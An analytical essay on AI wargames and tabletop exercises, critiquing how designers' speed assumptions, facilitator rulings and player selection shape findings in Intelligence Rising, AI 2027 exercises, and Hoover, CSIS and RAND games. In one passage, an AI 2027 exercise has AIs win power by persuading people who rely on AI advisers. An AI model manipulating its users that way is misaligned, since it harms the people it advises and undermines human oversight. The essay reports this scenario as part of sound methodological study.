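
The first term covers the six ways to fail exactly once, and the second covers six successes in a row. If the designers raise *p* from 50 to 90 percent, the share of games that reach AGI rises from 11 to 89 percent, even if the players' strategy doesn't change.

| Chance of moving up each turn | Games that reach AGI in six turns | Games that reach AGI in eight turns |
|---|---|---|
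| 50% | 11% | 36% |
| 75% | 53% | 89% |
| 90% | 89% | More than 99% |

The number of turns affects how often games reach AGI about as much as the odds do. If an organizer shortened an eight-turn game to six turns to save time, the share of games that reach AGI at the middle setting would fall from 89 to 53 percent, unless someone also adjusted the odds.

In most real games, players can affect the odds, but the designers' choice of speed still influences how useful the players' policies look. Suppose a treaty takes ten percentage points off the chance of success each turn. In the fast six-turn game, this lowers the share of games that reach AGI from 89 to 66 percent, so the treaty prevents AGI in 23 games out of 100. In the slow game, the share falls from 11 to 4 percent, so it prevents AGI in only seven. By that count, the treaty looks more effective in the fast game. But it looks more effective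 in the slow game if we consider only the games that would have reached AGI without it, because it prevents AGI in most of those, compared with about a quarter in the fast game.

The track also measures only how fast AI capabilities advance. Suppose a team that has reached AGI needs one more successful throw, at even odds, to equip its armed forces with it, and can try only if it reached AGI by the fifth turn. Even in the fast game, only 30 percent of games would then end with AGI in military use. Designers who leave out this step assume that armed forces field AGI as soon as it exists, which is the assumption defense analysts most dispute.

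### Intelligence Rising

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried an unstructured AI strategy role-play in 2017 and turned it into a structured game, Intelligence Rising, in 2019. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what the game's facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. The paper classes Intelligence Rising as a tabletop exercise designed mainly for teaching, but it is also a wargame because its teams compete and their moves change what happens next.

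Players usually form four teams, two for states and two for technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* gives China, the United States, OpenAI and DeepSeek as examples. Each turn, every team picks two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to divide its AI research. The teams commit to their moves without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator then works out all the results together. A team can also keep its policies or research secret, and the facilitator then resolves them in private.

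Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power, which help the facilitator decide what its policies achieve. These numbers then change as a result of the policies. Dice add some luck. But the actions are so open-ended that the facilitator still has to make many rulings on the spot.

Research in the game follows a technology tree, a diagram of which advances depend on which others. The designers later simplified it into two lanes, one for AI that works with language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The top of the tree's four levels is "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It can be either an AGI, which here means a system that pursues goals on its own, or a large collection of AI services. Along the way, AI applications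 produce what the designers call "concerns", harmful side effects that players can try to reduce.

The designers limited policy actions to two per turn to make attention scarce. This is realistic, since a president can't deal with everything at once, but it ties the government's speed to the length of the turn. In a six-turn game, a government gets 12 policy actions, however well organized it is. If the designers let AI climb the tree in half as many turns, the government gets only six actions in that time.

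The designers say they made AI progress faster than their own median estimates, partly to change players' expectations, and later found that speed more accurate than they had expected. This is some evidence for a faster capability pace, because people who knew the field well underestimated it. But the evidence comes from comparing the game with real events, so playing it 43 times added nothing. Real events have also tested only part of the tree, since AI has not yet changed society as much as farming did. Good progress up to 2024 does not show how long the last level will take. The designers' estimates of technical progress are also weak evidence about fielding pace.

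Players who watch AI go from chatbots to something like a second industrial revolution in an afternoon may well leave expecting faster progress. If they do, a later survey of those players would partly measure the influence of the game's designers, who intended to change their expectations.

### What kept happening

Some events recurred. The companies usually raced each other. They stressed safety when talking to governments, but often gave it low priority internally. Teams tried to accumulate researchers, computing power and data. American companies and their government often clashed over autonomous weapons, then settled by trading policies or resources. Disruption to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the world less stable. States often reached international agreements, which later came under strain.

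According to Axios, states in the games that thought they were losing sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the designers said they had grown more concerned about this.

This finding supports a common fear about the real race, that a country might start a war over AI before anyone has the decisive system. Players chose to attack without being told to, but the game may have made attacking more attractive than it would be in life. Horowitz thought such an attack very unlikely unless a government saw AGI as a finish line. In Intelligence Rising, the track has a top level, the teams have formal victory conditions, and everyone knows the game will end that day, so a player who starts a war in the last turn doesn't have to live with the aftermath. Secret research makes an attack less likely, since a team that can't see how close its rival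 is may not know when to strike.

"Sometimes" is also vague. After each game, facilitators could fill in a form to record how prominent military action and ten other themes had been, but they did so for only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games. Much of the evidence about the rest comes from the facilitators' memories, and a war is easier to remember than an uneventful negotiation.

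Another recurring outcome more clearly reflects a design choice. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems for states unless governments regulated early or invested in foresight. They report that companies outpaced governments in most games. Governments reacted late, and even their early policies were often too weak.

The players' choices also affected the results. Most players did not act early when they could have, although many knew a good deal about AI. It is fair to conclude that these players, with two actions per turn and fast technology, failed to keep up. The games cannot show whether real governments will also fail, because the designers assumed how fast AI would progress.

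### Who judged the games

Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who had all helped to design Intelligence Rising, facilitated the games. They were also three of the four authors who interpreted the results. They acknowledge this overlap and say that, as designers and facilitators, they pushed the stories in particular directions "both explicitly and implicitly".

The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any games, gave each of the other three a summary of the forms from the games that author had facilitated. Each then listed his answers to three questions on his own before they met to group the answers under common headings. This kept the most forceful person from dictating the list, but their views were still not independent, because they had been comparing notes and adjusting the game together for years.

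Some of their conclusions also draw on knowledge from outside the games. For example, they conclude that a few companies and states hold most of the power to steer AI, and they cite as evidence the concentration of talented researchers at DeepMind in 2019 and the more recent rush to buy AI chips.

The facilitators' rulings also varied. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give nationalizing a company as one example. Suppose the American team takes over its leading AI company. One facilitator might rule that the company gains access to government money and computers, and let it climb a level immediately, while another might rule that half the engineers resign and the company loses a turn. Both rulings are plausible, but they could lead to opposite conclusions about whether nationalization helps a country win the race.

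Facilitators also differed in how they decided whether an advanced AI system was safe, although nobody knows how safe such a system would be. One ruling may let a state keep its victory, while another may end the game in catastrophe for everyone. Players may remember the catastrophe as the result of their own recklessness, when it depended just as much on the facilitator's view of a hard technical problem.

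Organizers can make rulings more consistent by appointing a separate control team or using a matrix that scores a move by the resources behind it. Either would make it harder for one person's opinion to decide a game's outcome, though someone still has to choose the team's members or set the matrix's numbers. Organizers could also have two facilitators judge the same move separately and publish how often they disagree. If they rarely disagreed, readers could worry less about which facilitator ran the game, but the facilitators might still share a mistaken view of AI.

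Intelligence Rising's designers wanted to explore possible futures and teach people about severe risks from AI, and a lively facilitator probably helps with both. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like members of the Trump administration to play, because it might help them realize that countries need to coordinate on AI. Teachers can reasonably choose a scenario that makes their point well, but the more carefully they choose it, the less the players' experience counts as independent evidence for that point.

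### The exercises behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known scenario of fast AI progress. It describes an American company whose AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years, while China tries to catch up. This scenario also drew on games, in the form of about 25 tabletop exercises, and on comments from more than 100 people.

The predicted dates rest on separate forecasts of when certain abilities will arrive and how much they will speed up research, so those 25 exercises do not confirm the dates. For instance, when AI first takes over most of the coding in the story, algorithms improve four times as fast as before, a figure the authors call their "uncertain best guess". Exercises can help show how a president, a company or a rival state might behave if AI did advance that fast.

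Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of the scenario's authors, also say that it shows AGI arriving somewhat earlier than their median estimates. Its date is closer to the mode, the single most likely date. The mode and the median can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029, 10 percent in 2030 and 43 percent later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and the forecaster sees an 80 percent chance that 2027 is wrong. The mode is a reasonable choice for a detailed story, which needs a particular date. A player who takes the story as the forecast will think its authors expect AGI sooner than they do.

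AI also progresses faster in Intelligence Rising than in its designers' median forecasts, partly because the designers wanted to change expectations. Kokotajlo and Lifland, by contrast, deny mixing prediction with recommendation and say they hope their story does not come true.

The group behind AI 2027 has kept running exercises, and two of them show how much the outcome can depend on the starting point. In one, an unusually cautious and competent US government led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. The AIs won easily in the other, where China was the cautious and competent power. That game began only about nine months before superintelligence, and China was behind in computing power and had nothing to offer the United States, which was in the lead and unwilling to compromise.

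The Chinese team had nine months, and diplomats can take years to negotiate an agreement. A policymaker could be right to conclude that only the United States can bring about a pause, but China may have lacked time rather than influence. Starting the same game three years earlier would help to show which. Another run might also have ended differently by chance, because the AI's goals were drawn at random from a set that included both friendly and hostile ones.

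The players' rulings on what AI can do mattered too. The AIs gained much of their power by persuading people who relied on AI advisers for important decisions. One player doubted afterwards that real AIs would be so persuasive. If the organizers had assumed that leaders would distrust their AI advisers, the humans might have had longer to respond, even with the same technology.

### Playing the same game at several speeds

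Organizers have a good reason to fix the premise of a game about how a government responds to an AI breakthrough. If players could decide that AI would stall, they would learn nothing about how to handle a breakthrough.

Real leaders rarely choose their crises either. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) gives three examples from recent presidencies. The attacks of September 11 reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, revolutions in Arab countries drew Barack Obama back into a region he wanted to leave, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of a stable relationship with Moscow. An official who has practiced with an unwelcome premise in a game may cope better with a real crisis.

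This justifies giving players a breakthrough, but not always giving them the same amount of time to deal with it. Officials who practice only with games in which AI advances quickly will tend to ask for emergency powers and ready-made plans, because nothing else works in the time available, while those who practice only with slower games may rely on legislation and training. Each group's advice could be sensible for the speed of progress in its games but poor if AI advances at the other speed.

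Designers could fix this by running the same game at several speeds. They could use the three settings in the table above, assign groups to them at random, and keep the roles, rules and facilitators the same. More of the fast games would reach AGI because of the speed setting itself, so the designers should compare what players do at the same point on the track, such as when a rival is one level from the top.

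If trailing states attacked at that point in half of the fast games and almost none of the slow ones, the danger of war would seem to depend on how little time players think they have. Governments could then reduce it by slowing AI or finding ways to reassure each other quickly. If trailing states attacked equally often at every speed, the danger would seem to come from having a finish line at all. Either result would be much more informative than another 43 games at one speed.

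A designer writing a slower version should lengthen the later steps as well as delay the first breakthrough. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, write that if AI took longer to surpass the best human programmers, they would also expect the later steps to take longer, because early difficulty suggests more difficulty ahead. They would therefore find a scenario that delays only the first breakthrough less plausible. The designer should separately vary how quickly armies adopt AI, because an army might take ten years to use an AI that took two years to build.

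The main obstacle is the time each game takes. A full game of Intelligence Rising lasts four to five hours, and Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter had not worked. Splitting 43 games among three speeds would give about 14 games at each, which could reveal a large difference in behavior but would easily miss a small one. The people involved would also vary between games. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that wargames described as analytic usually have few runs, too few control games, and many uncontrolled variables, including the players and adjudicators.

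Smaller games would make the comparison easier. RAND's Breakwater, from April 2026, needs only two players, whereas Intelligence Rising usually has eight to 12. Organizers could run a two-player game several times for each session of the larger one. But one cautious or reckless player can determine the outcome of a game that small, so organizers would need many pairs at each speed to separate the effect of time pressure from the players' temperaments.

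## Repeated wargames and what their results are evidence of

A few research groups have run crisis games as experiments, in which several groups of players face the same crisis and the organizers change only one or two features from group to group. The organizers varied how accurate an AI weapon was, how well its crew had trained, or how much players knew about a rival's AI, but none varied the speed of AI progress. The results are therefore evidence about fielding pace and effect pace, and only for kinds of AI that armed forces could expect to have soon.

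### The Hoover Institution's misfiring weapon

The largest of these games comes from the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports on 214 players in 48 teams, with backgrounds in universities, intelligence agencies, the armed forces and government. A Hoover archive entry, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas), appears to describe the same game and dates it from August 2023 to November 2024.

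The players acted as deputy cabinet officials advising the US president in an imagined 2026. *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation*, the Hoover Institution's briefing slides, describes a crisis in which Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group near Taiwan and had shot at one of its helicopters. The American crews were overworked, and their commander wanted to switch on a new AI system that linked the ships' defenses and chose targets. It could also fire without human approval, which would make it 25 to 30 percent more effective, according to the slides. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

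In the first move, each team recommended rules for opening fire, which ranged from holding fire at all costs to letting the AI choose its targets and shoot. The researchers told some teams, chosen at random, that the system had assessed threats correctly in 70 to 85 percent of tests, and told others 95 to 99 percent. In a swarm of 40 boats, the less accurate system would misjudge 6 to 12 and the other no more than 2. The researchers also varied whether the crew had only basic training or had practiced under stress in conditions much like the crisis.

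Neither change had a statistically significant effect on the teams' choices. (Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time.)

In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had killed Chinese fishermen serving in the militia. Some teams then learned that Xi Jinping had secretly told colleagues the time was ripe to take Taiwan, and that China was claiming control of the surrounding sea and air. Others learned that China had condemned the attack but called for calm, and that its boats had moved away from the carrier group. Unsurprisingly, this difference affected how teams responded. Because the two versions differed in several ways, the result does not show which piece of news mattered most.

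Teams tended to be consistent. Of those that leaned toward aggressive options in the first move, 94 percent did so again in the second, compared with 65 percent of those that had first leaned toward calming the crisis. A team could count as aggressive without proposing to attack anyone, because Lamparth and colleagues classed 12 of the 14 options in the second move as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence and deterring China to preserve the status quo. They acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare players. They also had three language models play the game. Depending on the model, the models chose between 9 and 16 of the 21 options about as often as people did, but they were more inclined to hold fire unless China fired first.

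Accuracy made no clear difference, which is the most interesting result for the pace of military AI. Engineers might need years to raise a system's accuracy from 80 to 97 percent. If officials would give the same orders either way, better AI would not by itself lead to faster use. But both groups had heard that the system had passed all its required tests, so they may have considered even 80 percent good enough.

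The sample was also too small to rule out a fairly large effect. Suppose the 48 teams were split evenly between the two systems, and half of those with the less accurate system let it choose its own targets. About 87 percent of the teams with the more accurate system would have to do the same for a standard test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference. If only 70 percent did, the researchers would probably find no significant effect, even though a gap of 20 percentage points would matter to a navy.

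The game also covered only the last step in fielding a weapon, when leaders permit its use. The designers assumed that the navy would have installed the system by 2026. If the date on the slides had been 2036, players could have made the same choices, so those choices are not evidence of when such a system will reach the fleet.

### Not knowing a rival's AI

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two exercises in early 2023 that varied what players knew about the other side's AI. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national-security experience, made decisions for Green State, an imaginary nuclear power whose ally was in a territorial dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the organizers randomly divided players between two rooms. Players in one room received an estimate of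 how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government, while those in the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple was using it.

CSIS had decided Purple's moves in advance, without telling the players. Purple began with a standoff, then launched a limited missile attack, and finally carried out widespread strikes that hit Green's satellites, early-warning radars and airfields. In the last round, players who didn't know the extent of Purple's AI chose a stronger military response, arguing that hitting hard would stop the war from growing. Those who did know chose more limited strikes and talked about leaving Purple a way out.

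The evidence for this danger is thin, though the danger is plausible and resembles Kreps's worry that governments will assume the worst about a rival's AI when they can't assess it. CSIS reported six statistical comparisons between the rooms, and only this one was significant. If the six were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. The players also discussed the crisis with others in their room, so the 29 players' opinions were not independent.

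CSIS drew much broader conclusions from the comparisons that found no effect, writing that different levels of AI had "no observable effect on strategy" and that AI "does not pose risks on its own". The exercises could not establish either point, because both groups faced a rival with AI and differed only in what they knew about that AI. Testing whether AI itself changes a crisis would require a group whose rival had none, which CSIS recommends for future research.

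With so few people, finding no significant difference is also weak evidence that none exists. In the first round, players who knew about Purple's AI picked the mildest kind of response ten times, and the others picked it four times. For responses of middling strength, the counts were 14 and 23. CSIS found no significant difference in the overall strength of the responses, but thought this pattern might mean that knowing about a rival's AI affects how players test the rival and signal to it. A larger study could test whether the pattern was due to chance.

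### RAND's thinking machines

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) draws on a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much freedom they gave their machines to show resolve. For example, a commander might put a ship's defenses on automatic partly so the enemy would notice and back off. This could work, but it would leave less time to correct a mistake.

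Wong and colleagues suggest that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. Both could be true if enemies and allies see the change differently. An enemy may feel freer to sink a ship with nobody aboard, while an ally may still regard the ship as proof of support.

RAND and CSIS seem to disagree about whether AI makes escalation more likely, but their games tested different things. In the CSIS exercises, people made all of Green's decisions and a script determined all of Purple's, so no machine could start a fight by reacting too fast. In RAND's game, players had to manage the machines' speed. The Hoover designers wrote the machine's mistake into the scenario. One cannot combine the three games' results to estimate how often military AI would cause a war.

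All three games also add AI to familiar forces. Since 1980 the US Navy has had guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and Hoover's imaginary system extends that idea to a whole carrier group. These games may help officials think about the AI that militaries will field in the next few years, but they give little guidance about AGI, which might design new weapons, plan the campaign or advise the president on whether to fight.

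### What a game can show

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) argue in *Wargaming for International Relations Research* for treating games as a source of data. Political scientists who study rare events, such as nuclear crises, have few real cases, and games provide simulated ones. The paper also emphasizes the games' ecological validity, meaning how closely the setting resembles the real one. Officials arguing in a group with incomplete information are in a more realistic situation than the same officials filling in a questionnaire alone.

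How much data a wargame must provide depends on the claim it is used to support. One session is enough to show that an option is conceivable. If one player uses a ship's autonomy settings to send a signal, planners know that a real commander might think of it too. The discovery is more informative when players invent the option themselves. The Hoover teams could tick a box for automatic fire, so choosing it did not reveal a new idea.

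Running a wargame several times can show that officials tend to notice a problem. In all four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, players wanted to know who had launched the cyberattack, and Smith and colleagues list this first among the key issues. But the script concealed the attacker and the organizers invited players to consider attribution, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if the four groups had raised the problem unprompted.

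To show that a condition changes decisions, organizers need groups that face different conditions, ideally with players assigned at random. Comparing the groups can be informative even when the players are much bolder than real leaders. Suppose 40 percent of teams attack when they know what a rival's AI can do, and 60 percent attack when they don't. Real leaders, who would face the consequences, might attack far less often in both cases. But if the game exaggerates boldness about equally in both groups, not knowing would still make an attack more likely. A forecaster could reasonably use the direction of that effect, but should not use either percentage.

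Edward Parson, who studies environmental policy and negotiation, doubted that most games could support such comparisons. In a 1996 chapter, summarized in the blog post *Parson: What Can you Learn from a Game?* (2007), he considered four uses of simulation games: running experiments, instructing decision makers, encouraging creativity and insight, and combining knowledge from different fields. He thought games were unsuitable for most experiments because organizers can rarely repeat a complex game under controlled conditions.

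The Hoover and CSIS designers reduced this problem by fixing what happened between moves. Every Hoover team saw the weapon misfire, and every CSIS player saw Purple attack, whatever they had done before. Like RAND's scripted turns, this makes the groups easier to compare but doesn't show where the players' decisions would have led.

Parson was more hopeful about using games to produce new ideas, provided that players could criticize the design in a sober discussion afterward. Such a discussion would be especially useful in games about military AI. A procurement officer who thinks the navy could not install a system by the date in the script could explain why, and the organizers could publish the objection with the results. Parson was wary of using games to teach officials about a complex problem, partly because officials may understand some important factors better than the designers do.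 How long it takes to equip a fleet is one example.

Smith and colleagues cite Parson's chapter in support of exploratory games like theirs, and exploration is close to the use he thought had been most valuable. But they also plan to judge which policies would be best by looking for trends across many runs of the same scenario. More runs would give a better idea of which policies players prefer, but not of whether those policies would work.

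In her 2020 dissertation at RAND's graduate school, Elizabeth Bartels divided policy games into four types according to what their sponsors want to learn. A system exploration game brings out experts' ideas about how a problem works. An alternative conditions game compares decisions made in different circumstances. An innovation game is meant to produce new options, and an evaluation game examines how a particular plan might perform.

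Robot Insurgency is mainly a system exploration game, while the Hoover and CSIS games compare alternative conditions. Readers who mistake one type for another can misread the results. For example, Robot Insurgency's players wanted a way to shut down dangerous machines selectively. That is a sensible suggestion for further work, but RAND did not test whether such a system would stop an attack. An evaluation game could test this by giving some groups the system and letting a control team or a set of rules determine how well it worked, though the result would then depend heavily on that team's judgment or those rules.

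War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* makes a similar distinction between broad questions, which tend to produce areas for further analysis, and narrower ones, which often produce specific hypotheses. Researchers still have to test those hypotheses by other means. They could test CSIS's finding about unknown AI, for instance, by checking whether governments in past crises struck harder when they knew little about an opponent's new weapons.

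### What more games cannot show

Repeating a wargame cannot show how likely its scenario is. The Hoover Institution says in an explainer that wargames "do not predict what will happen in conflict or crisis", and that they are mainly useful for understanding the choices behind an outcome.

Suppose a perfectly realistic game showed that a government would attack 30 percent of the time when a rival was about to deploy AGI. Someone who thinks there is a 2 percent chance of such a crisis by 2035 should put the chance of such an attack at 0.6 percent, while someone who thinks there is a 40 percent chance of the crisis should put it at 12 percent. Another hundred sessions might change the 30 percent to 28 or 33, but the two people's estimates would still differ by a factor of 20.

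Games are also weak evidence about effect pace, because it depends on politics as well as battles. A tactical game such as the one by Tarraf and colleagues cannot show whether a rival facing autonomous vehicles would back down, build its own or attack early. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against using combat games to answer such questions, since military and political topics require different information and a single game can rarely treat both rigorously. So even if AI-equipped forces won most simulated battles, an analyst would still not know whether or how soon the balance between two states would shift.

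### Checking players against real attacks

Real events could be a rough check on what players say. If an AI company announced within a week that its own agents had broken into another firm's computers, that would match the timing in RAND's script and fit the Robot Insurgency players' view that the government might need AI companies' help to trace such an attack.

It would still be weak evidence about the crisis RAND imagined, because a break-in at one firm would not force a president to choose between confronting and cooperating with China before anyone knew who was responsible.

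The company would also be unusually well placed to find the answer, because the agents were its own. A hostile government running the same agents would try to hide its role. If criminals used a model that anyone can download, the developer might have no records of what the agents did.

One case also could not show how long it usually takes to identify an attacker. A better check would use a list of attacks by AI agents, with the dates when each attack began, when the victim noticed it and when someone identified the source. The list would have to include attacks that nobody traced, because leaving them out would make attribution look faster and easier than it is.

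## Who takes part, what they may say and who pays

Who attends an exercise can distort its findings. Organizers choose whom to invite, and busy officials then decide whether to spend two hours on an imagined AI crisis. Officials who expect AGI in the 2060s are more likely to decline, so they will probably make up a smaller share of participants than of the government as a whole.

### Fifty seats in four rooms

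Smith and colleagues published a roster for RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 seats, and analysts from RAND and other research organizations filled the other 33.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government principals (the most senior officials) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
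| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

The four groups differed in ways the totals don't show. Officials filled every seat in the fourth run but only 6 of the 39 seats in the first three. In the third run, 9 of the 12 players were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues write that players in all four runs thought the government was poor at shutting down connected machines, but players in the fourth run were speaking from experience, while most in the third were outsiders.

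Because the groups vary, a finding they agree on is less likely to come from one profession alone. But RAND also changed the script slightly between runs, so disagreements between groups could be due to either the players or the script.

The roster groups current and former officials together, although a serving civil servant knows more about what an agency can do today than a deputy secretary who left years ago. It has no category for employees of AI companies, and RAND sought outside analysts from universities and think tanks. In 1995, RAND's exercises on information warfare included people from the telecommunications industry, whose networks were under attack in the scenario. Girven says industry leaders have taken part in the wider Day After AGI series.

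### Who gets invited, and who accepts

RAND first invited officials whose current or most recent office had done significant work on AI policy. It then added people from agencies with major national-security duties that AGI might affect, people recommended by invitees or by RAND's own AI policy experts, and policymakers who had worked on AI and expressed an interest in it.

Each of these routes favors people who already take AGI seriously, though some do so more than others. AI policy offices attract staff who think AI matters. People tend to recommend colleagues they meet through their work, and RAND's AI experts probably know few officials who ignore the subject. Inviting people who have expressed an interest selects for it directly. Choosing by agency is the fairest route, because a Treasury official can be invited without having an opinion about AGI. But someone still has to judge which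 agencies AGI might affect, and that judgment depends on how widely they expect AI to matter.

The effect can be large even if nobody intends it. Suppose a department has 200 eligible officials, 40 of whom take AGI seriously. If half of those 40 accept an invitation and a tenth of the other 160 do, 20 of the 36 participants will take AGI seriously. Their share would rise from 20 percent of eligible officials to 56 percent of participants.

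People can be interested in AGI without believing it is near. Lindsay has written at length about AGI but puts its chance of arriving by 2041 at about zero, and someone like him might take part because he enjoys the argument. The people most likely to be missing are those who never think about AGI, such as a budget officer or the manager of a shipbuilding program. They matter to how fast the military can field AI because they would have to find the money and rewrite the contracts.

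Smith and colleagues defend the mix by saying they wanted both technical experts and nontechnical policymakers with an interest in AI, because such people might make policy in a real crisis. This is probably true of the advisers, but presidents choose treasury secretaries for other reasons, and a treasury secretary would have to attend the meeting even without an interest in AI. The selection does little harm to RAND's main purpose of collecting problems to work on, since one well-informed player is enough to notice a problem. It is more likely to mislead readers who take "many participants" to mean many officials.

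### Word of mouth

Players came to the strategy game Intelligence Rising mainly by word of mouth. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this kept the players concentrated around groups interested in AI strategy and risk. The facilitators ran 21 of the 43 games in the UK, seven in the United States, seven in other countries and eight entirely online. Players tended to be younger, better educated and more affluent than the general population.

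Five of the games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and in which many people work on AI risk. These games had 20 to 60 players each, while the others usually had 8 to 12, so the conferences accounted for 12 percent of the games but between a fifth and a half of the players.

The other 38 games were for existing groups. Seven were for think tanks or other nonprofits, seven for university courses, six for other training courses, six for student groups, four for AI companies, three for academic groups, two for insurers and three for other clients. There was no category for governments or armed forces, so the finding that governments usually react too slowly probably came largely from people outside government imagining how one would act.

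Most players in at least ten games worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training for such work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this expertise made the players' moves more realistic. That is a good argument about the moves of AI companies, but players who know how a laboratory trains a model don't necessarily know how long a defense ministry takes to buy one.

The facilitators also noticed that players' backgrounds affected what they did. Players with technical training often concentrated on AI capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to regulation or markets. An organizer could therefore change the course of a game by inviting different players.

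But players often resisted the game's suggestion that one company could grow rich enough to "capture the future". The facilitators discuss this under the heading of common misconceptions, but grant that the players may have been realistic about how markets work. So even a group drawn largely from people interested in AI risk can doubt that the leader will gain a decisive advantage.

### What people know but cannot say

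Even in a balanced group, some participants cannot share relevant facts. An intelligence officer who has read a secret assessment of China's military AI cannot cite it in front of people without security clearances. Many AI researchers have no clearance, and even those with one can see particular information only if officials decide they need it. Employees of AI companies must usually keep quiet about unreleased models.

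Suppose the officer says she doubts that a new targeting system would work in a war, and a laboratory employee says he would plan for AGI sooner than most people do. She may have seen the system fail in a secret test, and he may have used a model that won't be public for months. Neither can reveal this, so both remarks sound like hunches to everyone else. Government secrets mostly concern armed forces, and so relate to fielding pace and effect pace, while company secrets mostly concern capability pace. This may help explain why defense analysts and AI-risk researchers can listen to each other for a whole day without changing their minds.

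Governments have tried several ways around this barrier, including giving outsiders security clearances. Members of JASON, the group of scientists who advise the US government, hold clearances, but for their study of AGI they heard only unclassified briefings. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had researchers with clearances who would advise US national laboratories on nuclear-security work. Such people can hear both kinds of secret, but they cannot explain their reasoning to the public.

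Clearing outsiders is also slow. The web page for LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* describes a report on how the US government could bring in AI experts during a crisis. The report covers several existing routes, including temporary transfers and consultant appointments. It concludes that clearances, long hiring times and conflict-of-interest rules slow all of these routes down, and that the routes would not provide the speed and scale that AI crises will demand. Conflicts of interest are especially hard to avoid in AI because many of the people who know most about the best models own shares in the companies that make them.

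Organizers can also hold two sessions, one private and one public. In March 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025), US lawmakers met privately with the military's Cyber Command, the Pentagon's AI office and its research agency, DARPA, before a public hearing on advanced AI. The lawmakers could compare what officials told them in private with the public testimony, but people who saw only the hearing could not. A classified annex to a public report has a similar drawback, because readers without clearances cannot see the evidence in it.

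A third way is to turn secret information into a form that more people may see. Anthropic worked with the agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal to build a filter that detects dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. The agency's specialists gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company's staff were allowed to read. Organizers of an exercise could similarly ask officials with security clearances to approve a range, such as two to six years for fitting a new AI system to a fleet, without revealing the programs it is based on.

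Other proposals address what AI companies keep secret. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would require the companies to be more open, even if only with government officials. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish information about how far they have automated AI research, and want Congress to protect whistleblowers. The Federation of American Scientists suggests permanent channels for companies to tell the government about new risks. All three proposals would help officials judge how fast AI capabilities are advancing, but only public disclosure would help the analysts and academics who make up most of the participants in many exercises.

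### Speaking without being quoted

Many organizers use the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what was said but not reveal who said it or who else attended. The main benefit is that people can speak candidly. A serving official can admit that her department has no plan for an AI attack without being named in the press, and an employee of an AI company can say that a rival's warnings are justified. Without the rule, both might only repeat their employers' public positions.

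But the rule keeps readers from checking who held which view. The report on the Federation of American Scientists' forum at the US Capitol, for example, does not show whether the doubts about a race with China came from soldiers, economists or campaigners. Smith and colleagues name none of the Robot Insurgency players. Organizers can still publish names without attributing remarks. The report by Toner and colleagues on automated AI research lists names and marks those who helped organize the workshop or draft the text.

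Without names, readers also cannot count the people who attend several events. In July 2025, two months before the Capitol forum, the Federation of American Scientists and its partner for the forum, the Future of Life Institute, held a roundtable that led to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). Oliver Stephenson, who contributed to the forum and its report, also wrote two of the three background papers for the roundtable. Some of the guests may have attended both events too. If so, any agreement between the two reports would partly come from counting the same people's views twice.

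It is also unclear how many different people played in RAND's larger series. Girven gives a figure of 1,400 player hours in two-hour sessions, so players filled about 700 seats. That could mean about 700 people who each came once, or about 230 who came three times on average.

It is also difficult to track how many participants change their minds. Suppose 8 of 20 participants expect AGI by 2032 before an exercise and 12 expect it afterward. As few as four people may have changed their minds, but all 20 could have, if the original eight gave up the view and the other 12 adopted it. Four changes would suggest that the exercise persuaded a few undecided people, while 20 would suggest that the answers were close to random.

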